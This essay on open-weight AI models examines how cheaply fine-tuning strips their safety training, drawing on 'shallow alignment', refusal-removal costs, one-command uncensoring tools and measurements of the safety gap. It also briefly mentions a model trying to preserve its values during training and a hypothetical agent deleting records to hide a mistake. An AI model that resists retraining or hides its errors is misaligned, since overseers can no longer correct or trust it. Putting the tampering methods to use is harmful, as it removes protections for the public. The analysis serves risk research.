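# Open-weight frontier models: can alignment that is cheap to undo still lead to safe outcomes?

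## Open weights, alignment and what it means to undo it

An open-weight model is an AI model with weights that anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. A closed model stays on computers that its developer or a partner controls, and outsiders can only send it requests. Developers of both kinds work on alignment, which means making a model's goals and behavior match what its developers intend. Part of that work is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline requests for help with serious harm. Another part tries to give the model good values more generally. Anyone who has an open-weight model's weights can remove this alignment with further training, for a small fraction of what the model cost to build.

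People who worry about powerful open-weight models disagree about whether alignment that is easy to undo makes them safer. Some think it protects nobody once the weights are released. Others reply that removing it still takes effort, that most users never remove it, and that the model is only one of several obstacles facing someone who wants to cause a disaster.

### What training puts into the weights

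A language model is a very long calculation. It turns text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a fixed order, and produces a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The calculation can be written as a short computer program, and the weights account for the model's size and expense. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard disk.

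The weights start as random numbers. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens of text and trains it to predict each next token. For each prediction, the training program computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The penalty is about 0.1 if *p* was 0.9 and about 4.6 if *p* was 0.01. The program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. As this is repeated over a large part of the written record, the weights come to encode a great deal of grammar, chemistry, programming and whatever else improves the predictions. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point to evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage and that developers find it hard to remove knowledge afterwards.

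A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it is given, and it will continue a request for a poison recipe about as readily as a request for a soup recipe. Post-training turns it into a model that answers questions and declines some of them. Developers train it on example conversations and with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and the program makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Post-training shapes the model's refusals and values, because the developer chooses the examples and the scores, and it also teaches skills. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the company's newest model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task.

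Suppose a developer post-trains a model to tutor mathematics by pointing out gaps in pupils' proofs, giving hints, and declining to write graded homework. The developer publishes the weights. Someone else downloads them, collects a few thousand conversations in which a tutor calls every proof brilliant, and trains the model on them. At first the model gives "brilliant" a low probability after a flawed proof, so the penalty is high and training changes the weights. After enough examples, the model flatters every pupil but keeps nearly all its mathematical ability.

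This further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data is called fine-tuning. The developer had also used fine-tuning to make the tutor honest. Nothing in the weights distinguishes the changes the developer wanted from those a stranger made later, which causes most of the difficulty with open-weight alignment.

### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

News reports often call any downloadable model "open source". Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, calls this an imprecise shorthand, since developers usually don't release their training data and code. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, uses "open weights" for the trained weights alone and "open source" for the weights plus the data and code needed to study the model fully or rebuild it. The OLMo models from the research institute Ai2 meet the stricter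 standard, while Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between because they come with much of their training data but not all of it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the official open-source definition requires.

Tampering means any change to a model's weights or internal workings meant to remove its safeguards. It hardly depends on whether the training data is also open. The person who spoiled the tutor needed only the weights and some new examples, not the original training data. Open data matters more to the people checking a model, who could use it to see what the developer left out.

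Open weights can also come with conditions. The licences in Lambert's survey range from permissive ones, which let people use, change and sell a model more or less as they like, to custom contracts. Under Kimi K3's licence, companies that sell access to the model and earn more than $20 million need a separate agreement. The licence for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, requires a security review of companies above $10 billion. Meta's licences forbid certain uses. Courts have hardly tested any of these terms. They may well restrain a firm with a legal department, but they do little to stop an anonymous person who has a copy of the model.

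### The leading open-weight models in December 2026

The open-weight models that matter most here are Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, Amazon's Ergo, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Mistral Large 4, a one-trillion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Kimi first among open-weight models, about three months behind the best closed model, and Ergo first among American open-weight models, about six months behind. The scores below are from two programming tests that Amazon (2026) ran on all four models when it released Ergo.

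| Model | Publisher | Weights public since | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | 4 November 2026 | 77.9% | 63.3% |
| Ergo | Amazon, United States | 1 December 2026 | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | 28 August 2026 | 69.5% | 36.9% |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 29 October 2026 | 59.1% | 30.1% |

Rankings below first place depend on who runs the tests. Mistral reports that its model scores 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but Amazon measured 30.1%. Based on its own figure, Mistral called the model the best open-weight model for coding, a few days before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out. Other companies are not far behind. DeepSeek publishes V4.1 Flash, Meta publishes Muse Spark Open, and Alibaba announced in July that it would release the weights of a 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen model. Because these publishers are spread across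 three jurisdictions, no single company or government decides whether strong open-weight models exist.

### Which safeguards survive publication

A model-level safeguard is a protection stored in the weights, such as the tutor's reluctance to do graded homework. A system-level safeguard is a protection that whoever hosts the model runs outside it. If pupils reach the tutor through a school website, system-level safeguards might include a filter that blocks abusive messages, a log that a teacher reads, and accounts that the school can close.

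The developer of a closed model controls both the safeguards trained into the model and those around it. Casper and colleagues describe how the leading closed developers combine safety training with classifiers (smaller programs that screen inputs and outputs) and enforcement of their rules against particular users. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the safety training is part of the file, but the classifiers and enforcement are not. An unaltered copy of Mistral Large 4 should therefore refuse the same requests on a stranger's server as on Mistral's. Mistral measured an average refusal rate of 96.6% on the malicious hacking requests in three public test sets, the highest among the open models it compared. That figure applies to the model as published and doesn't indicate how it behaves after someone has fine-tuned it not to refuse.

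System-level safeguards are not part of a model's weights. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, which Casper and colleagues think is valuable, but anyone running the model can switch the filter off with no effort. The developer also cannot monitor these users or ban their accounts, because their requests never pass through its computers.

Companies that host or use an open-weight model can restore some of the safeguards lost when its weights are released. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) puts the minimum for GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes and calls the hardware hurdle brutal. Because these models are so large, many users rent access from a hosting company, which can run filters and close accounts much as a closed developer does. A business that lets a model act on its own also decides what files and tools the model can reach. Avijit Ghosh, who works on AI policy at the model-sharing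 site Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on this surrounding system. But the person running the copy chooses whether to have any of these safeguards, and somebody who wants to do harm will choose not to.

### Why nobody can recall a release

A real case like the flattering tutor occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published later that year and which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If gpt-oss-120b had turned out to have the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have changed or deleted the copies already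 on other people's machines.

Withdrawing a model from the main download sites still makes it much harder to find, and ordinary users move to newer models anyway. But withdrawal does not reach people who have a reason to keep the old copy. The safeguards in that copy stay as they were on the day of release while methods of attack improve, so a technique invented in 2028 will work on weights downloaded in 2026.

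The developer's last real chance to act comes before publication, and Z.ai used it briefly. It presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights, explaining that the model had become better at finding security holes than planned and needed hardening first. According to KIberblick, the promised date passed before the weights appeared on 28 August, only two weeks after the announcement. By Z.ai's own figures, the published model scores 54.4 on a test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 24.4 for its predecessor.

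### Three things that "undoing alignment" can mean

Arguments about open weights tend to conflate three different changes to a model. Each requires the tamperer to supply something different, and evidence about one does not apply to the others.

Removing refusals is the simplest way to undo alignment. The tutor that declines to write graded homework learned how to write it in pretraining, and later training only made it more likely to decline than to comply. A tamperer has to shift only that preference and can leave the knowledge unchanged. Casper and colleagues note that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They also cite experiments in which fine-tuning for innocent purposes accidentally brought out harmful behaviour, so a school that trained the tutor on its own syllabus might find it handing over homework answers.

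Replacing a model's values or goals is different from removing its refusals. In the flattery example, the altered tutor's answers serve the pupil's approval instead of the pupil's learning. This affects choices that no list of forbidden requests would cover, such as which mistakes the tutor mentions, how hard a problem it sets next, and whether it suggests asking a human teacher. Either change can happen without the other, so a tutor with no refusals may still mark a proof honestly, and a flattering one may still decline to write the homework. Values matter most when a model works for hours as an agent with nobody monitoring its actions, because there may be no harmful request to refuse. They are also central to loss of control, where an AI system pursues its own ends in ways that people can no longer stop. A change of values is also harder to notice than a loss of refusals, since the flattered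 pupil is pleased with the tutor.

Some developers use a model's ignorance as a safeguard. Teaching the model a dangerous skill it lacked removes that safeguard, though strictly speaking it doesn't undo any training. If the tutor's developer had kept all Welsh out of the training data, someone who wanted it to flatter pupils in Welsh would first have to teach it Welsh, which takes a large body of Welsh text and far more training than a change of tone. Casper and colleagues read the research so far as supporting this difference. Filtering out whole fields of science or engineering seems to build a more durable safeguard, while filtering meant to shape simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or refusal, does not. They add that one attempt at filtering, on gpt-oss, didn't work, and that skills with both good and bad uses, especially hacking, may be hard to filter out.

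*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training before the open release. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the published version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for Kimi K3, the model both started from. The removal therefore took away less than a fifth of the improvement over Kimi K3, and the rest presumably came from better programming in general. Someone who wanted to restore the missing skill would be adding to a model that is already a strong hacker, rather than teaching it to hack from scratch.

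Someone planning an attack needs a model that has the necessary skill and no longer refuses to help, while someone who wants an AI agent with no regard for human interests needs to change the model's values and may not care about refusals.

### The question

Casper and colleagues concede that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that the practical aim is therefore to make harmful fine-tuning burdensome. If they are right, there will be flattering tutors once the tutor's weights are public. Whether pupils end up worse taught depends on how many of them use an altered copy, whether schools notice, and whether flattering tutors were already easy to find. A few altered tutors would do little harm, but if a model could help cause an epidemic, a single altered copy might be enough for someone who wanted to cause one.

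Suppose a method aligns the copy a developer publishes but does nothing for the copies other people alter. Under what conditions do we still avoid catastrophe, whether from people misusing altered copies or from those copies escaping human control?

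## The argument that removable alignment gives no protection

The pessimistic answer is that once a published model is capable enough, its developer's alignment work makes no difference to whether a catastrophe happens. The argument has five premises:

1. Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove the safeguards in them.
2. Nobody can recall the copies.
3. Among the many people who hold a copy, at least one will remove the safeguards and intend mass harm.
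4. The model is capable enough for that person to cause a catastrophe with it.
5. The rest of society cannot stop the attack or absorb it.

If all five premises are true, publishing the model leads to a catastrophe however well the developer aligned it. If the premises are only probable, the conclusion is also only probable.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, touched on all five when open models were far weaker than they are now. They wrote that no method reliably stopped people from getting round a published model's safeguards, and that a release has no "undo" function. Few people had the skill and computing power to misuse such a model well, but the number was growing as more people studied computer science and more guides to fine-tuning appeared online. They thought the models of 2023 were arguably not capable enough for the most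 extreme attacks. They tentatively concluded that publishing advanced AI would help attackers more than defenders. They recommended keeping some future models closed "at least initially", because a model too dangerous to publish now may become safe to publish once society is more resilient.

The argument also applies to loss of control if whoever holds the weights is careless rather than malicious. However, the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), thinks closed models' lead over open ones would limit that danger.

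### Why the conclusion needs all five premises

The evidence so far suggests that removing a model's safeguards costs far less than training a new model. If it cost as much, the model would go on refusing to help someone who downloaded it to start an epidemic, and that person would be no better off.

If the developer could recall the copies, it could withdraw the model as soon as anyone discovered the danger, although this would be too late to stop an attack that nobody foresaw. Without a recall, the danger keeps accumulating because the copies stay available year after year to anyone who wants them. Seger and colleagues add that a software update usually helps the person who installs it, whereas a safety update often takes something away. People who want what it removes have a reason to keep the old version.

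The argument also holds only if the model can do serious damage. None of the thousands of stripped models mentioned earlier has caused a catastrophe. They were easy to alter, impossible to recall and available to anyone with bad intentions, but they weren't capable enough. So stripping the refusals from a new model within hours of its release is little evidence of catastrophic risk unless we also know what the model can do.

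Defences outside the model can stop even a capable attacker. Someone planning an epidemic, for example, may have to order DNA from a supplier, which could check the order. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. This defence is weak at present, but a law could strengthen it without changing any model. Whether a model is "capable enough" depends on such defences. A model that finds software flaws is far more dangerous where people take months to repair them than where they take hours.

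### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The idea that a technology could be too dangerous to spread widely is older than the debate about open weights. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines that anybody could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, in which case hundreds of people might each have destroyed a city. This didn't happen because nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to make.

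The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent crimes, no authority can solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as at least 15% of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

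The more damage a single attack does, the harder it can be to carry out and still leave the world vulnerable. Bostrom imagines a world where five semi-skilled people can build a small nuclear bomb in a year, and most cities would probably survive. If the same effort could produce a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years. An open-weight model that helps with hacking would therefore have to enable a great many attacks to devastate a civilisation, but a single attack might be enough if the model helps create a pandemic.

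Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Overcoming Bias, 2018) that he had yet to see any data series showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs or computers. He also warned against reasoning about policy from unlikely extremes. The objection has some force against claims of a general trend, but it is weaker against a claim about a particular model, because people can test that claim.

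### How likely is it that one holder attacks?

Let *N* be the number of people who could both remove a model's safeguards and attempt a catastrophic attack with it. Let *p* be the chance that any one of them does so. Each person refrains with probability 1 − *p*. If their decisions are independent, all of them refrain with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one attempt is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

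With 10,000 capable holders, this comes to about 63% if *p* is 1 in 10,000 and about 1% if *p* is 1 in a million. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured *p* or the number of capable holders.

| Chance that a given holder attacks | 100 holders | 10,000 holders | 1,000,000 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | almost 100% |
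| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

The chance of at least one attempt depends on the product of *N* and *p*, which is the expected number of attackers. When the product is 1, the chance is 63%. When it is well below 1, the chance roughly equals the product. Because nobody can recall the copies, the chance also grows over time, just as it would with more holders. If *p* is 1 in a million per year, 10,000 holders produce a 1% chance in one year and a 9.5% chance over ten.

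So whether "someone will do it" depends on two numbers, *N* and *p*, that people on both sides mostly guess. Downloads are a poor guide to *N*, because most people who download a model could not carry out a catastrophic attack even with its help. If *p* were 1 in 10,000 across the world's population, 800,000 people would be ready to attempt mass murder. If it were 1 in a million, 8,000 would be.

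Amodei, chief executive of the closed-model developer Anthropic, thinks *p* has been low among capable people because someone who can make a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. Exceptions such as Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, are rare. Amodei worries that AI will give the same ability to disturbed people who lack the skill and discipline. In the formula, a better model raises *N*, and the people it adds have a higher *p* than those who were already capable.

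He thinks the best objection to his view is that disturbed people may not want to use biological weapons even if they can, because the weapons might infect them, require months of patient work and make it hard to choose victims. He calls this flimsy protection, since some terrorists do plan patiently, and a motive this rare "only has to materialize once". But he would still bet that an attack won't happen the moment it becomes widely possible.

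### What if the holders' decisions are not independent?

Real people influence each other and live through the same events. Bostrom expects that after one attack with an easily made nuclear weapon, the idea would occur to people everywhere. Imitation raises the expected number of attacks, but it can't change the chance of a first one, which is all the formula measures. Imitation matters greatly for hacking, where the total damage depends on the number of attacks, and much less for a pathogen that needs only one release.

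Uncertainty about *p* changes the result when it applies to every holder at once. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 for everyone or 1 in a million for everyone. With 10,000 holders, the formula gives 63% for the first value and 1% for the second, so the right answer is their average, 32%. Putting the average value of *p* into the formula instead gives about 40%, which is too high. Holders in the same group also shouldn't count separately, because a cult with fifty chemists makes a single decision about whether to attack. Both corrections lower the estimate, but neither makes it negligible if *N* is large.

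Alexander also expects the government to panic and ban open-weight models after the first small disaster, perhaps an AI-assisted anthrax letter that kills two people. A ban couldn't delete existing copies, but it could prevent the release of stronger models, and the same alarm might lead to better defences. This argument for waiting depends on small attacks coming before large ones. Alexander admits that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the time when AI makes attacks twice as effective and the time when it makes them a thousand times as effective. The first attack could then be the catastrophe. But he thinks it more likely that attacks will become more frequent as they become deadlier, and that hacking alone will get people's attention.

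### The unilateralist's curse

The formula comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), which is about a different problem. In it, any one of several well-meaning agents can take a step that affects everybody. Each agent estimates the step's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the step is harmful, *p* is the chance that a given agent mistakenly thinks it beneficial, and the formula gives the chance that at least one of them acts. With more agents, the most optimistic one is more likely to be badly wrong.

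This describes the companies that publish models better than it describes terrorists. In one of the paper's examples, an action's net harm equals one standard deviation of the agents' errors in estimating its value. Each agent then has a 16% chance of mistaking the action for a beneficial one, and with four agents the chance that at least one acts is about 50%. With seven, the number of companies named earlier as publishing or planning to publish strong open-weight models, it would be about 70%, even if none of them were reckless. No company can withdraw another's release, so the most optimistic one decides for all of them.

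Bostrom and colleagues recommend that agents in this position become more reluctant to act alone. If every agent follows the same rule, each of two agents should act only when the estimated benefit exceeds about half a standard deviation, and each of four only when it exceeds a full one. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes this advice and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede the historical record doesn't clearly support it. Unilateral action has often turned out well. The case for caution is strongest when a mistake can't be undone, as with publishing weights.

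### Which open-weight models does Amodei accept?

Open-weight supporters often describe Amodei as their main opponent. In July 2026, dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, signed a letter asking the American government not to restrict open-weight models. The letter, which Microsoft (2026) published, presents open weights as a way to make advanced AI more accessible and adaptable. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls Anthropic the most prominent holdout.

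Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, which he considers a risk whether or not the weights are public. His second concern is misuse and misalignment. He thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones in this respect, because it is very difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them. But he sees no point in forbidding American businesses to use them, since terrorists are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses.

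Amodei therefore wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. In August he welcomed reports that the Trump administration planned to test open-weight models as they approached the frontier. Of the five premises, he accepts that published safeguards are weak and that releases are permanent, and he wants tests to establish whether a given model is dangerous enough for that to matter. He rejects the signatories' claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he fears it would help attackers more, because a virus spreads by itself while vaccination takes years to organise.

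Amodei's standard is much narrower than the view that no powerful model should have open weights, but he gives no threshold for "dangerous". Alexander calls the statement ambiguous for this reason, since the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Anyone applying the standard would already have to decide whether Kimi K3.1 Pro is too good at hacking for its weights to be published.

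Amodei's proposals also work differently for open weights. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests. The government can block an open release but cannot reverse one, so testing has to find the danger before release. That requires testing more than the model as published, and Seger and colleagues recommend that assessors also consider how people might fine-tune it.

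Anthropic would gain if rules held back its open-weight competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, see a risk of regulatory capture, where safety rules protect the largest companies. Amodei's incentives are a good reason to check his claims about biology against other evidence, but they don't affect whether released weights can be recalled.

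### From "removable" to "illusory"

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system for an attack depends on its developers' safeguards. If the five-premise argument is right, this is false of an open-weight model, and its safeguards are illusory, meaning the same things would happen without them. But a safeguard isn't illusory just because someone can remove it. One that fails against a determined attacker still gives partial protection if it changes what happens with everyone else.

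Most people have no reason to alter a model's values. A school that downloads the honest mathematics tutor will usually want it to stay honest, and its pupils benefit from the developer's work even if someone else makes a flattering version. The same applies to accidents. When a company lets a model manage its files overnight, whether the model deletes records to hide a mistake depends on its original training, and nobody involved is trying to undo it.

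Refusals also stop some people who do want to cause harm. Most of them aren't very motivated, and an angry person may give up after a refusal even if they could have found a way around it. This might apply even to mass violence, since many people who attempt it are incompetent and put in little effort. Alexander notes that the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist attacks by non-state groups is zero.

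Once one skilled person has removed a model's refusals, they can upload the altered copy for everyone else to use. A casual user then has to find and download a large file, but doesn't have to train the model. This deters casual users least when the model runs on an ordinary laptop. For the largest models, an unskilled user also needs expensive hardware or a hosting company willing to run the altered copy.

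Suppose the expected number of attackers among a model's holders would be 1 if it had no safeguards, with casual people accounting for 0.9 and determined ones for 0.1. By the earlier arithmetic, the chance of at least one attempt is 63%. It falls to 9.5% if refusals put off all the casual people, and to 42% if altered copies are so easy to find that refusals put off only half of the casual people. These numbers are again illustrative, but they show that refusals give no protection only if almost all the danger comes from people who won't give up, or if altered copies are as easy to obtain as the original.

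The pessimists may be close to right about who the dangerous people are in the case of pandemics, because an attack probably takes months of work even with a model's help, and somebody that patient can find a copy with the alignment removed. They are probably wrong about fraud, harassment and simple hacking, since reducing casual misuse prevents real harm even if some criminals get around the protection. Partial protection becomes dangerous when a developer mistakes it for complete protection and publishes a model it would otherwise have kept closed.

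### Should developers align open-weight models differently?

People who work on alignment disagree about what to aim for if anyone can undo the result. Some want models to be corrigible, meaning they accept correction and do what the people responsible for them ask. They would prevent misuse with safeguards outside the model, namely classifiers and limits on who may give it instructions, or by removing dangerous knowledge from the model. They fear that training a model to act on its own values generalises poorly and could produce a model that nobody can steer.

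Others reply that this plan suits closed models better than open ones. Nobody can force a person running their own copy to keep a classifier, so the values trained into the weights may be the main safeguard left. Fine-tuning can remove those values too, but it takes more work than switching off a classifier.

Supporters of corrigibility answer that a motivated person will get past either obstacle, and they doubt that a lazy person would cause a catastrophe. They accept some additional minor harm in exchange for AI that serves people with very different preferences. Their opponents largely agree about the motivated person but put more weight on ordinary harm. Some of them conclude that, whatever values open-weight models have, governments will have to restrict their spread before they become truly dangerous.

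Making a model resist retraining might not solve the problem, because a model that resisted strangers might also resist its developer, who may need to correct a mistake. When Redwood Research and Anthropic found a model trying to preserve its values during training, a common objection was that the researchers would otherwise have complained about how easily its harmlessness could be removed. *Corrigibility's Desirability Is Timing-Sensitive* says this is false, but understandable because other researchers had recently published such complaints about open-weight models. The two worries concern different people. We want the developer to be able to change the model before release without strangers being able to change it afterwards, yet both do it by the same kind of training.

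If nobody alters it, a corrigible model is about as safe as the intentions and competence of whoever runs it, while a model with good values might still refuse that person's worst requests. That is an advantage when the developer can't choose who uses the model. But someone who retrains the model can override either corrigibility or good values, so the choice between them matters only for the copies that people leave unaltered. The number of those copies depends partly on how hard it is to alter one.

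## What it costs to undo alignment

The pessimists' first premise is that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove its safeguards. In 2023, a team undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, for less than $200 of computing. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists this among several successful experiments from those years, including one in which researchers altered a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service. Those models are now obsolete. Since then, removing safeguards has come to require much less skill, while the leading models have grown far larger.

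### Why removal costs so little

Safety training is a small part of training a model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of training an open model with 32 billion weights. Training took about 56 days on 1,024 high-end chips, at an estimated cost of $2.75 million. Pretraining and its extensions took about 47 of those days, and post-training took about nine. Post-training also covered mathematics, programming and conversation, so safety training took only part of the nine days.

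The share looks even smaller if we count text instead of days. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), pretraining the 7-billion-weight Olmo model took 5.93 trillion tokens, while post-training for the whole Olmo 3 family took 45 billion, less than 1% as many. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports a similar imbalance for another model, with about 235,000 chip-hours of pretraining and 4,000 of post-training. Some newer models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, get much more post-training, but much of the extra training teaches skills, which a tamperer wants to keep.

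This small share of training changes behaviour a great deal. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 at each stage. On one set of harmful requests, the pretrained model gave unsafe answers 39% of the time. The finished conversational version did so 3.9% of the time, and the version that reasons at length before answering did so 7.6% of the time. In the conversational version, the first round of post-training cut the rate to 3.0%, and later rounds raised it slightly, even though the developer wasn't trying to remove the model's alignment.

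In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave an explanation of why safety training is easy to undo that is still influential, though the models they studied are now old. They compared the probabilities that a safety-trained model and its pretrained-only version gave to each token of harmful answers. The two models differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that. They called this alignment "shallow" because safety training had mostly taught the model to open with a refusal. Forcing the pretrained-only Llama 2 to begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut its rate of harmful answers from 69% to 2% without any training, because text that opens with an apology rarely goes on to give instructions.

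Ordinary safety training puts little pressure on a model's behaviour after the opening words of its answer. People who write example conversations don't include answers that start to explain a crime and then turn into refusals. In reinforcement learning, a model that always refuses in its first sentence never produces the harmful sentences that could have followed, so the grader never penalises them. This makes the training quick to undo. When Qi and colleagues retrained the safety-trained model to comply with harmful requests, its predictions for the opening tokens changed most, and six updates to the weights raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88%.

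Later work has found the same weakness and made some progress on it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that suppresses unsafe text about three times as strongly as a standard one, including well into the answer. This helps against people who try to trick an unaltered model, but how well such methods work against someone who retrains the weights is a separate question. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) still described technical protections for open-weight models as immature.

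In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested whether refusal is separate from moral understanding inside Olmo 3. The model learned to represent the difference between moral and neutral content during pretraining, and post-training shifted that representation once without rebuilding it. The signal behind refusals mostly formed in post-training, with only a faint precursor in the pretrained model. In Olmo, it was also largely separate from the signal behind moral judgments. A tamperer can therefore remove the refusals and leave most of what the model understands intact.

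### How much do refusals hide?

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tried to measure what becomes available when a model no longer refuses requests. They tested five Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and five Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion, comparing the originals with copies whose safeguards they had deliberately removed. They also fine-tuned some copies on harmless examples to see whether a well-meaning user could weaken the safeguards by accident.

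They made two measurements on each model. The first, *a*, is its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about knowledge that would be useful for weapons but is harmless in itself. The second, *c*, is the share of openly dangerous requests that it complies with. They call the product *a* × *c* the model's effective dangerous capability. The safety gap is the difference between this product after removal and before it:

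safety gap = (*a* × *c*) after − (*a* × *c*) before.

On the biology questions, accuracy rose from about 55% in the smallest Llama model to about 85% in the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Removing them usually raised compliance from under 5% to as much as 95%. If we multiply accuracy by compliance, using 5% and 95% for both models, the gap between the original and altered versions is about 0.50 for the smallest (0.52 minus 0.03) and about 0.77 for the largest (0.81 minus 0.04). The original models score close to zero at almost every size, so the gap widens only because the larger models are more accurate. Testing only the published versions would show almost no increase in danger as the models grew. Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested altered versions of the models they examined.

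The direction of this result is more trustworthy than the numbers. Each question has four options, so a fully compliant model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing and have an "effective dangerous capability" of 0.25. Answering an exam question is also much easier than guiding somebody through months of laboratory work. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their product is too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones. They studied only two families of models, neither with safeguards designed to resist tampering.

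### Who pays which part of the price

Removing a model's alignment takes money, computing power and skill, and running the model afterwards takes hardware. The model may also lose some capability.

People can rent chips, so getting enough computing power is mostly a matter of money. FAR.AI's software could alter models of up to roughly 300 billion weights on one machine with eight high-end chips. At the $2 per chip-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume, such a machine costs $16 an hour, so even a hundred hours of trial and error would cost $1,600. Larger models are harder to alter. For the 405-billion-weight Llama, Dombrowski and colleagues had to write separate software and work on a compressed copy, and one of their two methods didn't work on it at all. Kimi K3 is about seven times as large as that Llama. To alter it, a tamperer would need many more chips and some experience of making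 machines work together, though a company or a criminal group could get both.

The need for skill has fallen fastest. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports that removing refusals required a working knowledge of a model's internals until a program released in late 2025 reduced it to a single command. People published about 89 newly altered models a month in the 22 months before the release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The program accounts for only a little over half of the models published since its release, so production by other means grew too.

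Sharing an altered copy removes only some of these costs for everyone else.

| Part of the price | For the person who removes the safeguards | For someone who downloads the altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| Money and computing power | Low for small and medium models, higher for the largest | Nothing for the removal itself |
| Skill | A single command for many models, real expertise for the largest | Enough to find the copy and run it |
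| Lost capability | Depends on the method and the model | The same loss |
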